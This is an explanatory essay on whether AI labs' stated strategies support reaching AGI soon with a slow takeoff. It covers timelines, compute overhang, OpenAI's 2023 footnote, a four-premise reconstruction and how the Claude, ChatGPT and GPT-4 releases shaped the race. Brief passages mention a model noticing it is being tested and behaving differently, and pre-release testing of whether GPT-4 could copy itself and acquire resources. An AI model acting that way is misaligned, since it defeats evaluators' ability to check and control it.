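# Do AI labs' stated strategies support shorter timelines as the safest path to advanced AI?

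## What timelines, takeoff and compute overhang mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build it, though their leaders have warned that it could end in catastrophe. In a February 2023 essay, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised to operate as if the risks were existential. In a footnote to that essay, which the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reprints, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then move slowly to anything stronger. This may seem surprising, because reaching AGI later would allow more safety work to be done first.

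Some people who worry about AI want AGI sooner because they think a late AGI might arrive more suddenly than an early one, and that a sudden arrival might be more dangerous than an early one. Others dispute this, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people on both sides using "soon", "slow" and "overhang" in different senses.

### AGI and transformative AI

The term AGI predates the companies now trying to build it, and its definition is still unsettled. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival the human brain and could work almost anywhere a human mind would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. In 2023 OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide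 a range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that this scale places frontier language models at a first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserves what most people had meant by AGI for a higher one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the mental range of a well-educated adult and scores ten abilities with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that measure and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

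Forecasts for AGI differ by decades depending on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean something milder by it. OpenAI's definition is the relevant one here because the argument at issue is OpenAI's.

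Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, used the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings on a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the LessWrong forum, distinguishes it from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effect on the world. AI systems that could develop a new technology without human scientists would count as transformative, but an AGI that sat unused on a server would not. Readers tend to underrate the scale of such a change. When Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history, the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

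### Timelines and takeoff

Timelines are the time from now until AGI or transformative AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 has short timelines, and someone who expects it in 2060 has long ones.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, describe a slow takeoff as lasting years or decades and a fast one as lasting months, weeks or days. If AGI came in 2029 and AI took until 2039 to far surpass people in almost everything, timelines would be short and takeoff would be slow. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster.

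Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, so a three-year takeoff is moderate by his definition and slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Bostrom's categories alongside an economic test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's test would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. The world economy now grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades.

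The term "slow takeoff" misleads people into thinking of long timelines, as Raemon complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon suspects that a gradual takeoff would, if anything, come sooner than an abrupt one, because middling AI systems would already be helping to build their successors. In an abrupt takeoff, AI adds little to its own development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

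Smoothness is separate from speed, though, and a clearer name for it is "continuous progress", which means progress without large sudden jumps in capability. If successive models can handle tasks that take a person ten minutes, then twenty, then forty, progress is continuous even if a new model appears every week. A jump from ten-minute tasks to month-long projects in a single model would be discontinuous, even after a decade of development. Much of the hope for a slow takeoff also depends on continuity, because a long takeoff could still include one jump too big for existing safeguards.

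### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is the gap between the computing power ("compute") that developers could put into an AI system at once and the amount they have used so far.

A lab might stop enlarging its training runs (the long computations that produce a model) for two years but keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the lab would end the two years with nearly five times the hardware it began with, and could then immediately try to use most of it in one run. The next model might be far stronger than the last, with no intermediate models for anyone to learn from. People dispute separately whether a lab could use the extra hardware that well.

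An older sense of the term concerns running models rather than training them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful systems by the time somebody writes the software, so one such system soon becomes many. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and perhaps eight to run. If that is roughly right, the machines that trained it could have run more than a thousand copies. A lab that trains at the limit of its hardware therefore has no overhang for training, but may have an enormous one for running what it has trained.

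*Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that some of the writer's friends gave several different definitions of the phrase, and recommends that people define it each time or drop it. The post's best candidate for a standard meaning is how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs, which is close to the definition above.

"Long timelines" can mean two things, as a commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* pointed out. AGI could be ten years away because the problem takes ten years of steady research, or because everyone stops for a decade and then builds it almost at once. Only in the second case would a decade of chip improvements go unused for AI. The claim that later AGI means more overhang is therefore plausible for a halt, but much less obviously true if AGI is simply hard to build.

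### The four combinations

Short or long timelines can each combine with slow or fast takeoff, giving four possible worlds. Cotra's two sketches, in which AI can automate all of scientists' intellectual work by 2028, illustrate the two worlds with short timelines. The LessWrong entry describes change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which gives a sense of where all four might end up.

If timelines are short, AGI arrives around 2028. In a slow takeoff, the world then takes years to become unrecognisable, while governments and companies adjust, well or badly. In a fast takeoff, automated AI research produces something vastly superhuman within months, while most of the physical world still looks the same. If timelines are long, AGI arrives around 2045. In a slow takeoff, it arrives in an economy that has used strong AI for years, and AI takes years more to far surpass people. In a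 fast takeoff, someone finds a missing idea when spare hardware is plentiful, and AI far surpasses people within weeks.

If timelines and takeoff speed could be chosen independently, a long timeline with a slow takeoff looks at least as safe as a short timeline with a slow takeoff, because it allows the same time to adjust during takeoff and more time to prepare beforehand. The case for wanting AGI soon therefore depends on the empirical claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, and informed people disagree about that. OpenAI's footnote linked early AGI with slow takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues instead that if full automation of AI research came only in 2045, the takeoff after it would probably be slower than in an earlier scenario. Planned Obsolescence also links slower takeoff with later arrival.

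### Forecast, value judgement and policy

"AGI will come soon" is a forecast, "sooner is safer" is a value judgement that relies a good deal on prediction, and "this lab should therefore move faster" is a policy. People often conflate these claims, but the second doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

People can expect advanced AI soon and still want it to arrive later. AI Futures Project forecasters have short timelines, but they spent most of a week on *How to pace the US frontier*, working out ways to slow the leading American developers. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently, and so disagree about what to do.

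Preferences about takeoff speed are also separate from preferences about timelines. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for pushing towards a slow takeoff wherever possible, because safety researchers would know much better what kind of system they were dealing with, and public concern could bring in perhaps hundreds of times more work on the problem than before. Someone can accept this without having a view on whether AGI should arrive in 2030 or 2050. The argument supports short timelines only if starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely.

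Getting from "sooner is safer" to "our lab should speed up" takes more premises. The lab's own efforts have to move the date, and they must not provoke rivals into a race that reduces safety by more than the earlier date improves it. Nor does a lab's speed show that it thinks moving fast is good, since it may think a slower pace would be safer but see no workable way to get one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* separates whether restraint is desirable from whether it is feasible, and is fairly pessimistic in absolute terms even about domestic regulation, which looks easier than an international deal.

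### The dates of training, internal use and release

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each before the next. For example, a lab might release a chatbot that answers questions, then one that can search the web, then one that can run errands on a user's computer. OpenAI described the plan in 2023 as a way to gain experience with its systems in the real world and to avoid having only one chance to get things right. The idea concerns the size of each step rather than the date of the last one, so a lab could complete the same series of releases by 2030 or by 2060.

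Delaying a release also delays only the public's access to a model. A model might finish training in January, start writing code for its own developers in February and reach customers in September. From February to September it is in internal deployment, which means the company that built it is using it before or without public release. If the lab postpones the launch until the following spring, customers wait longer, but the developers still have the model and may be using it to build the next one.

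AI Impacts distinguishes between stopping training and stopping deployment. A lab that stops only deployment can still learn from its training runs how to make more powerful models. Safety researchers need not lose much either, provided the lab shares the models with them. The main loss is society's chance to prepare, which seems to require wide use. But a release also brings in revenue, investment and talent, which speed up progress, so holding one back may slow progress somewhat. A claim that a lab slowed down is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of the dates moved.

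### Four positions on speed

A lab's published strategy can stand in one of four places on speed:

- It endorses shorter timelines as safer. The lab argues that AGI soon carries less risk than AGI late.
- It accepts speed as the price of something else, such as influence over how the industry behaves, or staying ahead of rivals it trusts less.
- It takes no position. The lab may list the tests a model must pass before release, and may even forecast AGI within a few years, without saying whether early or late would be better.
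- It opposes speed. The lab wants frontier capabilities to advance more slowly than they otherwise would.

The top two are easy to confuse, because both lead a lab to train large models as fast as it can. One test is whether the lab would still have a reason to hurry if every rival credibly agreed to slow down. It would if it thought delay itself was dangerous, but not if it had accepted speed only to keep up.

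Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance while development continues, so a person can oppose speed without wanting development to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

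A lab's statements and its conduct need separate scores on this scale. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* imagines ExxonMobil issuing a statement that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. The statement might be sincere, and an environmentalist might be right to welcome it, but it wouldn't show what the company is doing about oil this year.

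OpenAI's conduct arguably departed from its stated strategy in two directions. Commenters on the reposted essay noted that Altman's later fundraising for chip manufacturing would add to the stock of compute that his footnote treated as a hazard. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4's release to avoid accelerating the field, which is odd for a company that wants AGI sooner. But conduct is no more reliable than stated strategy as evidence of what a lab believes, since a lab can sincerely want a slower pace and still train at full speed because a rival does.

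## OpenAI's 2023 case for short timelines and a slow takeoff

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, about three months after it released ChatGPT. In a footnote, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "many of us think" the combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff is safest. He argued that if AGI came soon, the labs would find it easier to coordinate, and a smaller compute overhang would probably make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

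Altman didn't say how many people at OpenAI held this view, or how confidently, and he didn't conclude that the company should work faster. The main text makes a different argument, for iterative deployment. OpenAI thought a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so the company expected to learn more from quick rounds of feedback than from planning without it.

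Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that a company acting on this argument would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch a Bing chatbot in February, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody had even partly adapted to any of them. Any case for hurrying has to come from the footnote.

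Altman also wrote that safety and capability often have to advance together, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to rise. He didn't say how to measure that ratio. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had commented on a draft of the essay that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). His *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) compares the draft with the published version, and only the published version mentions the ratio. Soares's impression was that Altman had reworded the essay to accommodate more views without changing his mind on the main disagreements.

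The essay also includes a vague plan for slowing down. Altman thought that coordination among the labs to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important, and that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the compute used for new models. He also expected that an AGI able to speed up its own development would make the final stages go quickly, even if the transition began slowly. The slow takeoff in the footnote is therefore more his hope than his forecast, and it would depend partly on labs deciding to hold back.

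Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* preserves OpenAI's page as it stood in March 2026, including an October 2025 note that the essay's description of the company's structure was out of date. Altman's later forecasts were similar to the footnote. TIME quotes his guess that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter much less, with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI has since described AGI as the product of steady, incremental improvement. These are forecasts of an early AGI and a slow takeoff, and neither gives a reason to think that reaching AGI early is safer.

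### The argument in four premises

The footnote is too short to assess as it stands. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to write out the strongest version of the argument. They worked from outside OpenAI, had no contact with its leaders and filled in a lot of the gaps themselves. Neither of them fully accepted the case, though both found it stronger than they had expected. They also added the word "continuous", which Altman hadn't used, because they thought he probably meant it. Their version has four premises:

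1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can make sense to give up early time for late time.
4. People can get safely through short timelines followed by a slow, continuous takeoff.

The first two premises aren't enough, because waiting longer might improve safety more than a slow takeoff would. The third premise is supposed to rule that out. The fourth matters because even the safest available path could nearly always end in disaster.

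Hadshar and Lintz concede that long timelines would be better if takeoff were equally slow. They defend short timelines only because they think waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Someone who rejects that premise therefore has no reason, on this argument, to want AGI sooner.

### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

Hadshar and Lintz want safety work and regulation to keep pace with capabilities. In a fast takeoff, governments would have little time to respond, and labs would have little time to reach an agreement after the danger became obvious. Safety researchers also hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, such as using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is less likely to work if the gap between generations is very large.

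A long takeoff could also provide a warning. Alexander imagines a model doing something frightening but limited, such as killing a few people with a drone, which leads governments and labs to take the problem seriously. Five years between that event and superintelligence might be enough for a useful response, but five months might not be.

A slow takeoff has the disadvantage of giving more companies and countries time to catch up, so more of them end up with powerful models. A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum post, thought this might be decisive and tentatively named long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest combination. The commenter worried most that nobody would solve the technical problem in time and that race pressure would push labs into deploying unsafe models. Long timelines allow more time to solve the problem, and a fast takeoff leaves less time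 for a race.

Another commenter replied that a slow takeoff would produce warnings, which would lead to better governance and reduce the pressure to rush. The first commenter agreed that the effect was real but doubted that it would outweigh the extra time for competition, though without much confidence either way. This disagreement is hard to settle in advance because it depends on whether a frightening incident makes rivals more cautious or more determined to win. The case for a slow takeoff seems better to me than the case for a fast one only if someone uses the extra time to slow down or improve safeguards.

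### Whether early AGI makes a slow takeoff likelier

Altman gave two reasons for the second premise, compute overhang and coordination. The overhang argument depends on how much progress a lab could make at once after a delay, which is a disputed technical question. The coordination argument is that labs could slow a takeoff if they were able to agree to do so. Hadshar and Lintz quote a later proposal by Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, under which the leading projects would agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

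Such a deal looked easier in 2023 than it might later. Hadshar and Lintz counted only a handful of frontier labs, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks and supported safety work. Training also took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. If AGI took decades, there might be more labs, some of them Chinese and some less cautious, and cheaper training might make them harder to spot. But Hadshar and Lintz add that future labs could be more cautious if understanding of the risks spreads.

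How much the Chinese labs matter depends on the length of the delay. One commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought they were an important consideration if the alternative was AGI in 30 years, but not if it was AGI in ten. Another thought a race among American companies was the more pressing worry, because those companies were several years ahead of China and much closer to one another. Forethought, a research group, gives some support to the concern about China over a long delay. It expects an American front-runner to build transformative AI if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, but thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to lead if that happens in 2045.

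Even if a deal is easier to reach early, it is not guaranteed. OpenAI's charter committed the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander welcomed the clause but asked who would judge those odds, and who would decide what counted as AGI and which projects were safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

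He also reconstructed a version of the argument that doesn't need a deal. Suppose the most careful lab is two years ahead of its rivals. It can slow down by two years in total before they catch up, and it can choose when. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years with weak chatbots, while waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years with the systems they most need to understand. The lab should therefore go at full speed until then.

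This works only if the lab keeps its lead, and Alexander doubted that any lab could. DeepMind believed it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then believed it was establishing one, but at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months. Startups matched its image generator, DALL-E, about as quickly. In his view, the labs had moved the whole field forward together, and none had gained a lead it could use later.

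A more basic objection is that no company can choose a slow takeoff. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post argued that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, but that OpenAI can bring AGI forward somewhat. Hadshar and Lintz accepted this. Soares similarly didn't expect gradual deployment to smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw.

The same commenter still thought that speeding up could be the better bet, and used illustrative odds to explain why. In one possible world, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 0 percent chance of survival if companies accelerate and a 1 percent chance if they don't. In another, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, accelerating gives a 25 percent chance of survival, compared with 3 percent otherwise.

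Nearly all of that result comes from the jump from 5 to 50 percent. With those numbers, acceleration would still give the higher chance of survival even if the second world had only a 3 percent chance of being the real one. If acceleration instead cut survival from 20 percent to 10 in the first world and raised it from 50 percent to 55 in the second, survival at even odds would be 32.5 percent with acceleration and 35 percent without it. The calculation is a sensible way to set out the choice, but it can't show that acceleration helps, because the size of the benefit is one of its inputs.

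Forethought's view that takeoff would be slower on longer timelines directly contradicts the second premise. Its research note gives two reasons for this view. First, better software, better chip designs and more chip factories can each speed up AI progress, and the fastest of these feedback loops will probably be automated first. A later takeoff would then rely more on building factories, which is slow. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer both to arrive and to improve afterwards.

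That last reason applies only if AGI comes late because it is hard to build. Altman's claim is about what happens if people wait, so he and Forethought could both be right.

### How much a late month has to be worth

Suppose a lab's haste makes takeoff start 24 months sooner and last 6 months longer. The lab loses 24 months of preparation before takeoff and gains 6 months during it. Haste therefore allows more useful preparation only if a month during takeoff is worth more than four months before it. In general, the value of a month during takeoff relative to a month before it must exceed the number of months lost divided by the number gained.

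Commenters on Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed at both quantities. One, discussing a pause, estimated that gaining six months now would mean losing about three months later, so a later month would have to be worth two months now to break even. Another thought time during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as time beforehand. At that ratio, 2.4 extra months of takeoff would make up for the 24 months lost, but if takeoff time were worth only twice as much, it would take 12. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the answer is very sensitive to both.

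The extra months are also uncertain. If hurrying has a 50% chance of lengthening takeoff by 6 months and otherwise has no effect on it, the expected gain is 3 months, and a late month has to be worth more than eight early ones. Alexander doubted that the extra time would come, that it would be worth so much, and that everyone would behave well when it came. Late months are worth much less unless the labs use their lead for safety work rather than lucrative products and governments respond sensibly to a crisis.

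There are still good reasons to value late time highly. Hadshar and Lintz expect researchers to do much of their most useful safety work once they have very powerful systems to work on. Alexander gives the example of alignment researchers in the 1970s, who would have had only industrial robot arms to study and wouldn't have learned anything useful. Regulators also tend to respond to technology that is already in use, and people adapt to AI partly by living with it.

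By 2023 alignment researchers had much more than robot arms to study. Those Alexander spoke to said they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models, and one thought that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Soares estimated that if capabilities research paused, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on, especially in working out what happens inside the models. A late month may still be worth more than an early one, but the difference is presumably smaller when researchers have useful systems to study in both.

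Time before takeoff also lets the safety field grow. *Are short timelines actually bad?* cites an estimate that the technical AI safety community was growing by 28 percent a year, which would make it about 64 percent larger after the 24 months in the example. If takeoff lasted 12 months without the hurry and 18 with it, the larger field would do as much research in its 12 months as the smaller field could do in nearly 20, so the longer takeoff would yield no extra research. This calculation is rough because it leaves out growth during takeoff and treats newcomers as equal to experienced researchers.

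Some of the growth might not happen if AGI were further away. The post suggests that university groups recruited partly because AGI seemed near, and that funders may have been reluctant to pay for more safety jobs before GPT-3 gave researchers something to test. But some research takes years however many people join, because each result builds on the one before. The post suggests that this is especially true of the theoretical work people can do before powerful systems exist.

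People can also value late time without wanting AGI sooner. In a later forum discussion, Tom Davidson preferred an international pause in two years to an immediate one, because AI systems would by then be better able to help with the problems the pause was meant to solve. His preference was about when to pause. Hadshar and Lintz's third premise goes further because it involves giving up early time in exchange for late time, which is possible only if the second premise is true.

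### Whether people could survive the path

Hadshar and Lintz say that they understand this premise least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is and neither of them has technical expertise. In the hopeful story, a safety test reveals a dangerous capability. The leading labs then agree to slow down before anyone releases a truly dangerous system, and use the time either to arrange a longer slowdown or to solve alignment well enough to go ahead.

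AI systems would do much of the alignment work. The hope is that people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it, and that fairly narrow AI systems can produce it. If today's models are safe and can help build slightly better assistants that are also safe, researchers might repeat the process with increasingly capable systems. Language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text, so they may also be easier to align than game-playing agents, which once seemed the likely starting point for AGI.

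One commenter doubted that judging the research would stay easy, because examiners can't tell how much smarter a model is once it surpasses them, and it may notice that they are testing it and behave differently. The commenter also doubted that narrow systems would be enough, since an AI that understood only chemistry could miss a danger in biochemistry. Soares thought using early systems to align later ones basically wouldn't work unless the early ones were already very well aligned.

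If the final stages go quickly, as Altman forecasts, the steps between models may be largest when the models are most dangerous, and researchers will have the least time to check one generation's work before relying on the next. The premise holds only if progress stays continuous until the end, not just at the start. In his draft, Altman hoped that gradual deployment would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. In the published essay, he changed the word to "minimize", which seems closer to what gradual deployment could achieve.

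### Whether the argument came after the decision

OpenAI was already building and selling frontier models when Altman argued publicly that this might be the safest course. Soares told him that the case for continuous deployment looked like a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of advancing capabilities. Alexander suggested that OpenAI might be an ordinary company that wanted to make money and issued reassuring statements to deflect criticism, though he was reluctant to believe it. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post had tried several times to explain the argument to effective altruists, and expected most outsiders to find it weak and attribute it to motivated reasoning.

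A suspicious motive is a reason to ask for better evidence than the essay offered, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and people with no stake in OpenAI have found parts of it persuasive. Conjecture, another AI company, asked for better evidence in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which argues that merely plausible arguments aren't enough to justify advancing capabilities. The demand seems reasonable, because the months given up by shortening timelines can't be recovered if takeoff turns out to be fast anyway.

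*Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agreed with Altman that short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, and its writer probably wouldn't have gone back to prevent the founding of OpenAI or DeepMind. But it still favored slowing capabilities down in 2023, because language models were already good enough for useful safety experiments and, in its view, takeoff had already begun. If that was right, the valuable late months had started, and Altman's argument had become a reason to prolong them.

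## How the releases of 2022 and 2023 affected the race

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 for fear of speeding up the field, and OpenAI gave the same fear as one of its reasons for waiting to release GPT-4. A lab that thought reaching AGI sooner was safer would seem to have little reason for such delays. Between those two decisions, OpenAI released ChatGPT, expecting very little to come of it, and that launch probably did more to start the race than the release of either Claude or GPT-4.

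### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic, whose founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it. As part of the same policy, Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress, and it tries to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it publishes nothing.

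The worry about demonstrations makes sense because rivals can learn from a product without knowing how it works. A rival that sees a chatbot hold a long conversation learns that such a chatbot can be built. If millions of people then use it, the rival also learns that building one is worth a lot of money.

But Anthropic delayed only the release, so its own progress didn't necessarily slow. It wanted to study models near the frontier without speeding up the deployment of dangerous ones.

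By March 2023 Anthropic had begun releasing Claude, on the grounds that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". This wording implies that some gap remained, so Claude may still have been ahead of anything the public could use. The size of the gap also depended on other companies, and once OpenAI had released something similar, Anthropic had lost most of its reason to wait. Its restraint therefore kept this kind of chatbot from the public for only about half a year, until a less patient lab released one.

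Nearly all of this rests on Anthropic's own account, written afterwards. Fortune (2024) notes that Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, had praised Anthropic's conduct the previous October. She also worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, which published a brief on "costly signals" in AI. These are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, and they are more believable than promises it can break without consequence.

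Holding back Claude seems like a big sacrifice in hindsight, because Anthropic gave up a chance to have the first hugely popular chatbot. It probably seemed a much smaller one in spring 2022, when even OpenAI didn't expect a chatbot to be a hit. Anthropic explained its decision in March 2023, so the explanation could hardly have reassured rivals before the race began. Labs now withhold models more often, but CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) attributes this to fears of misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, rather than fears of provoking competitors.

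### What OpenAI expected from ChatGPT

OpenAI nearly dropped ChatGPT, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). A team started building the chatbot in early 2022 because conversations would provide constant feedback for training. The first testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data, and it released the general chatbot to the public almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted he hadn't known whether it would work.

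Employees who knew about ChatGPT's launch placed bets on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes, but Brockman announced a million users within five days. Many other employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. Toner later said that the board hadn't heard about it in advance and found out on Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that Altman appears to accept this. Some estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) put ChatGPT at 100 million users by January.

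The release of ChatGPT does not look like an attempt to bring AGI forward. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI's business customers were already using, so the company seems to have thought it was putting a friendlier interface on an old capability. Kahn raises the more cynical possibility that OpenAI wanted attention while it was raising a large round of venture capital, and reports OpenAI's reply that the timing was a coincidence. Neither explanation requires anyone at OpenAI to have had a view about whether AGI should come soon.

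The low expectations are weaker evidence that OpenAI was careful. If the board and much of the safety staff didn't know about the launch, OpenAI probably hadn't thought very hard about how rivals would respond.

### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google declared an internal "code red" because chatbots threatened to answer questions that people had been typing into its search engine. Search brought in about 60 percent of Google's revenue, and the company had more than 90 percent of the search market. In early March, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, cited a report that ChatGPT had "upended the work of numerous groups" at Google. The company reportedly created a fast track through its internal safety and ethics reviews, and it launched its own chatbot, Bard, within four months of ChatGPT.

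Google had previously been more cautious. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) explains that embarrassments such as Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users easily prompted to repeat racist statements, had made large companies reluctant to release their most advanced systems. ChatGPT made waiting look expensive as well. In a February 2023 newsletter, CSET observed that the contest between Microsoft and Google had already been at the centre of hundred-billion-dollar stock market swings, and that the money seemed to have changed how developers weighed the risks.

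Unlike Google, Microsoft had little to lose by disrupting search, because its search engine, Bing, had about 3 percent of the market. In January 2023 it announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI that included up to $10 billion of new investment, and by February it was building OpenAI's technology into Bing and its Office software.

Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2016, had already invested $3 billion in it, and was selling a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model. The case that ChatGPT changed a company's plans is much stronger for Google, which had its own chatbot and had chosen not to release it.

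This evidence is mostly about products. Google launched Bard earlier than it otherwise would have, but that doesn't mean anyone will reach AGI earlier by the same amount. Moving staff and billions of dollars into language models presumably also speeds up research, though nobody knows by how much.

### Whether a rival would soon have released a similar product

*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If so, ChatGPT changed who led the race more than it changed when the race began.

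Pichai was speaking three years later, and he had an interest in making Google look only slightly late. He also said that the chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and, in NDTV's fuller quotation, that releasing it then would have carried "a lot of risk". Goldman points out that the problems remained after Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, and that Google's search summaries later included advice to eat glue and rocks. A company waiting for its chatbot to become reliable might have waited much longer than a few months. Even with a code red, Google took nearly four months to launch Bard.

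A startup might have released a chatbot sooner than Google or Meta. Axios argues that OpenAI went first because smaller companies had less money and reputation at risk. Anthropic had a suitable model but was deliberately waiting. OpenAI's customers could have built a chatbot on GPT-3.5, but none had produced anything with ChatGPT's appeal, and OpenAI had almost given up on the idea. The technology was widespread enough for someone to stumble on a popular chatbot eventually, though the demand for one was apparently much less obvious.

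Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes an industry in which rivals can match a breakthrough within months. That doesn't settle how much ChatGPT sped up the race, because after its release competitors were spending heavily and knew what they were trying to match. A reasonable guess is that it brought the race forward by between several months and a couple of years.

The claim that someone else would soon have released a chatbot anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. Suppose three labs each have a chatbot ready but would prefer to wait a year. If one expects another to launch in six months, it may launch now, and the other two then lose their reason to wait. Anthropic's experience with Claude was fairly similar.

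### GPT-4's delay and the forecasts of acceleration

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The training that ended in August was probably the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model afterwards. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and the safety work before its launch, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, partly because of "acceleration risk". This is the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and accelerate AI timelines, each of which OpenAI wrote would heighten the risks of AI to society.

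It isn't clear how much this concern about acceleration delayed the release. It may have added several weeks or nothing, since OpenAI had plenty of other work to do in those months. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a safety group, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with crimes and to make fewer things up, which also made it a better product. The company ran internal tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

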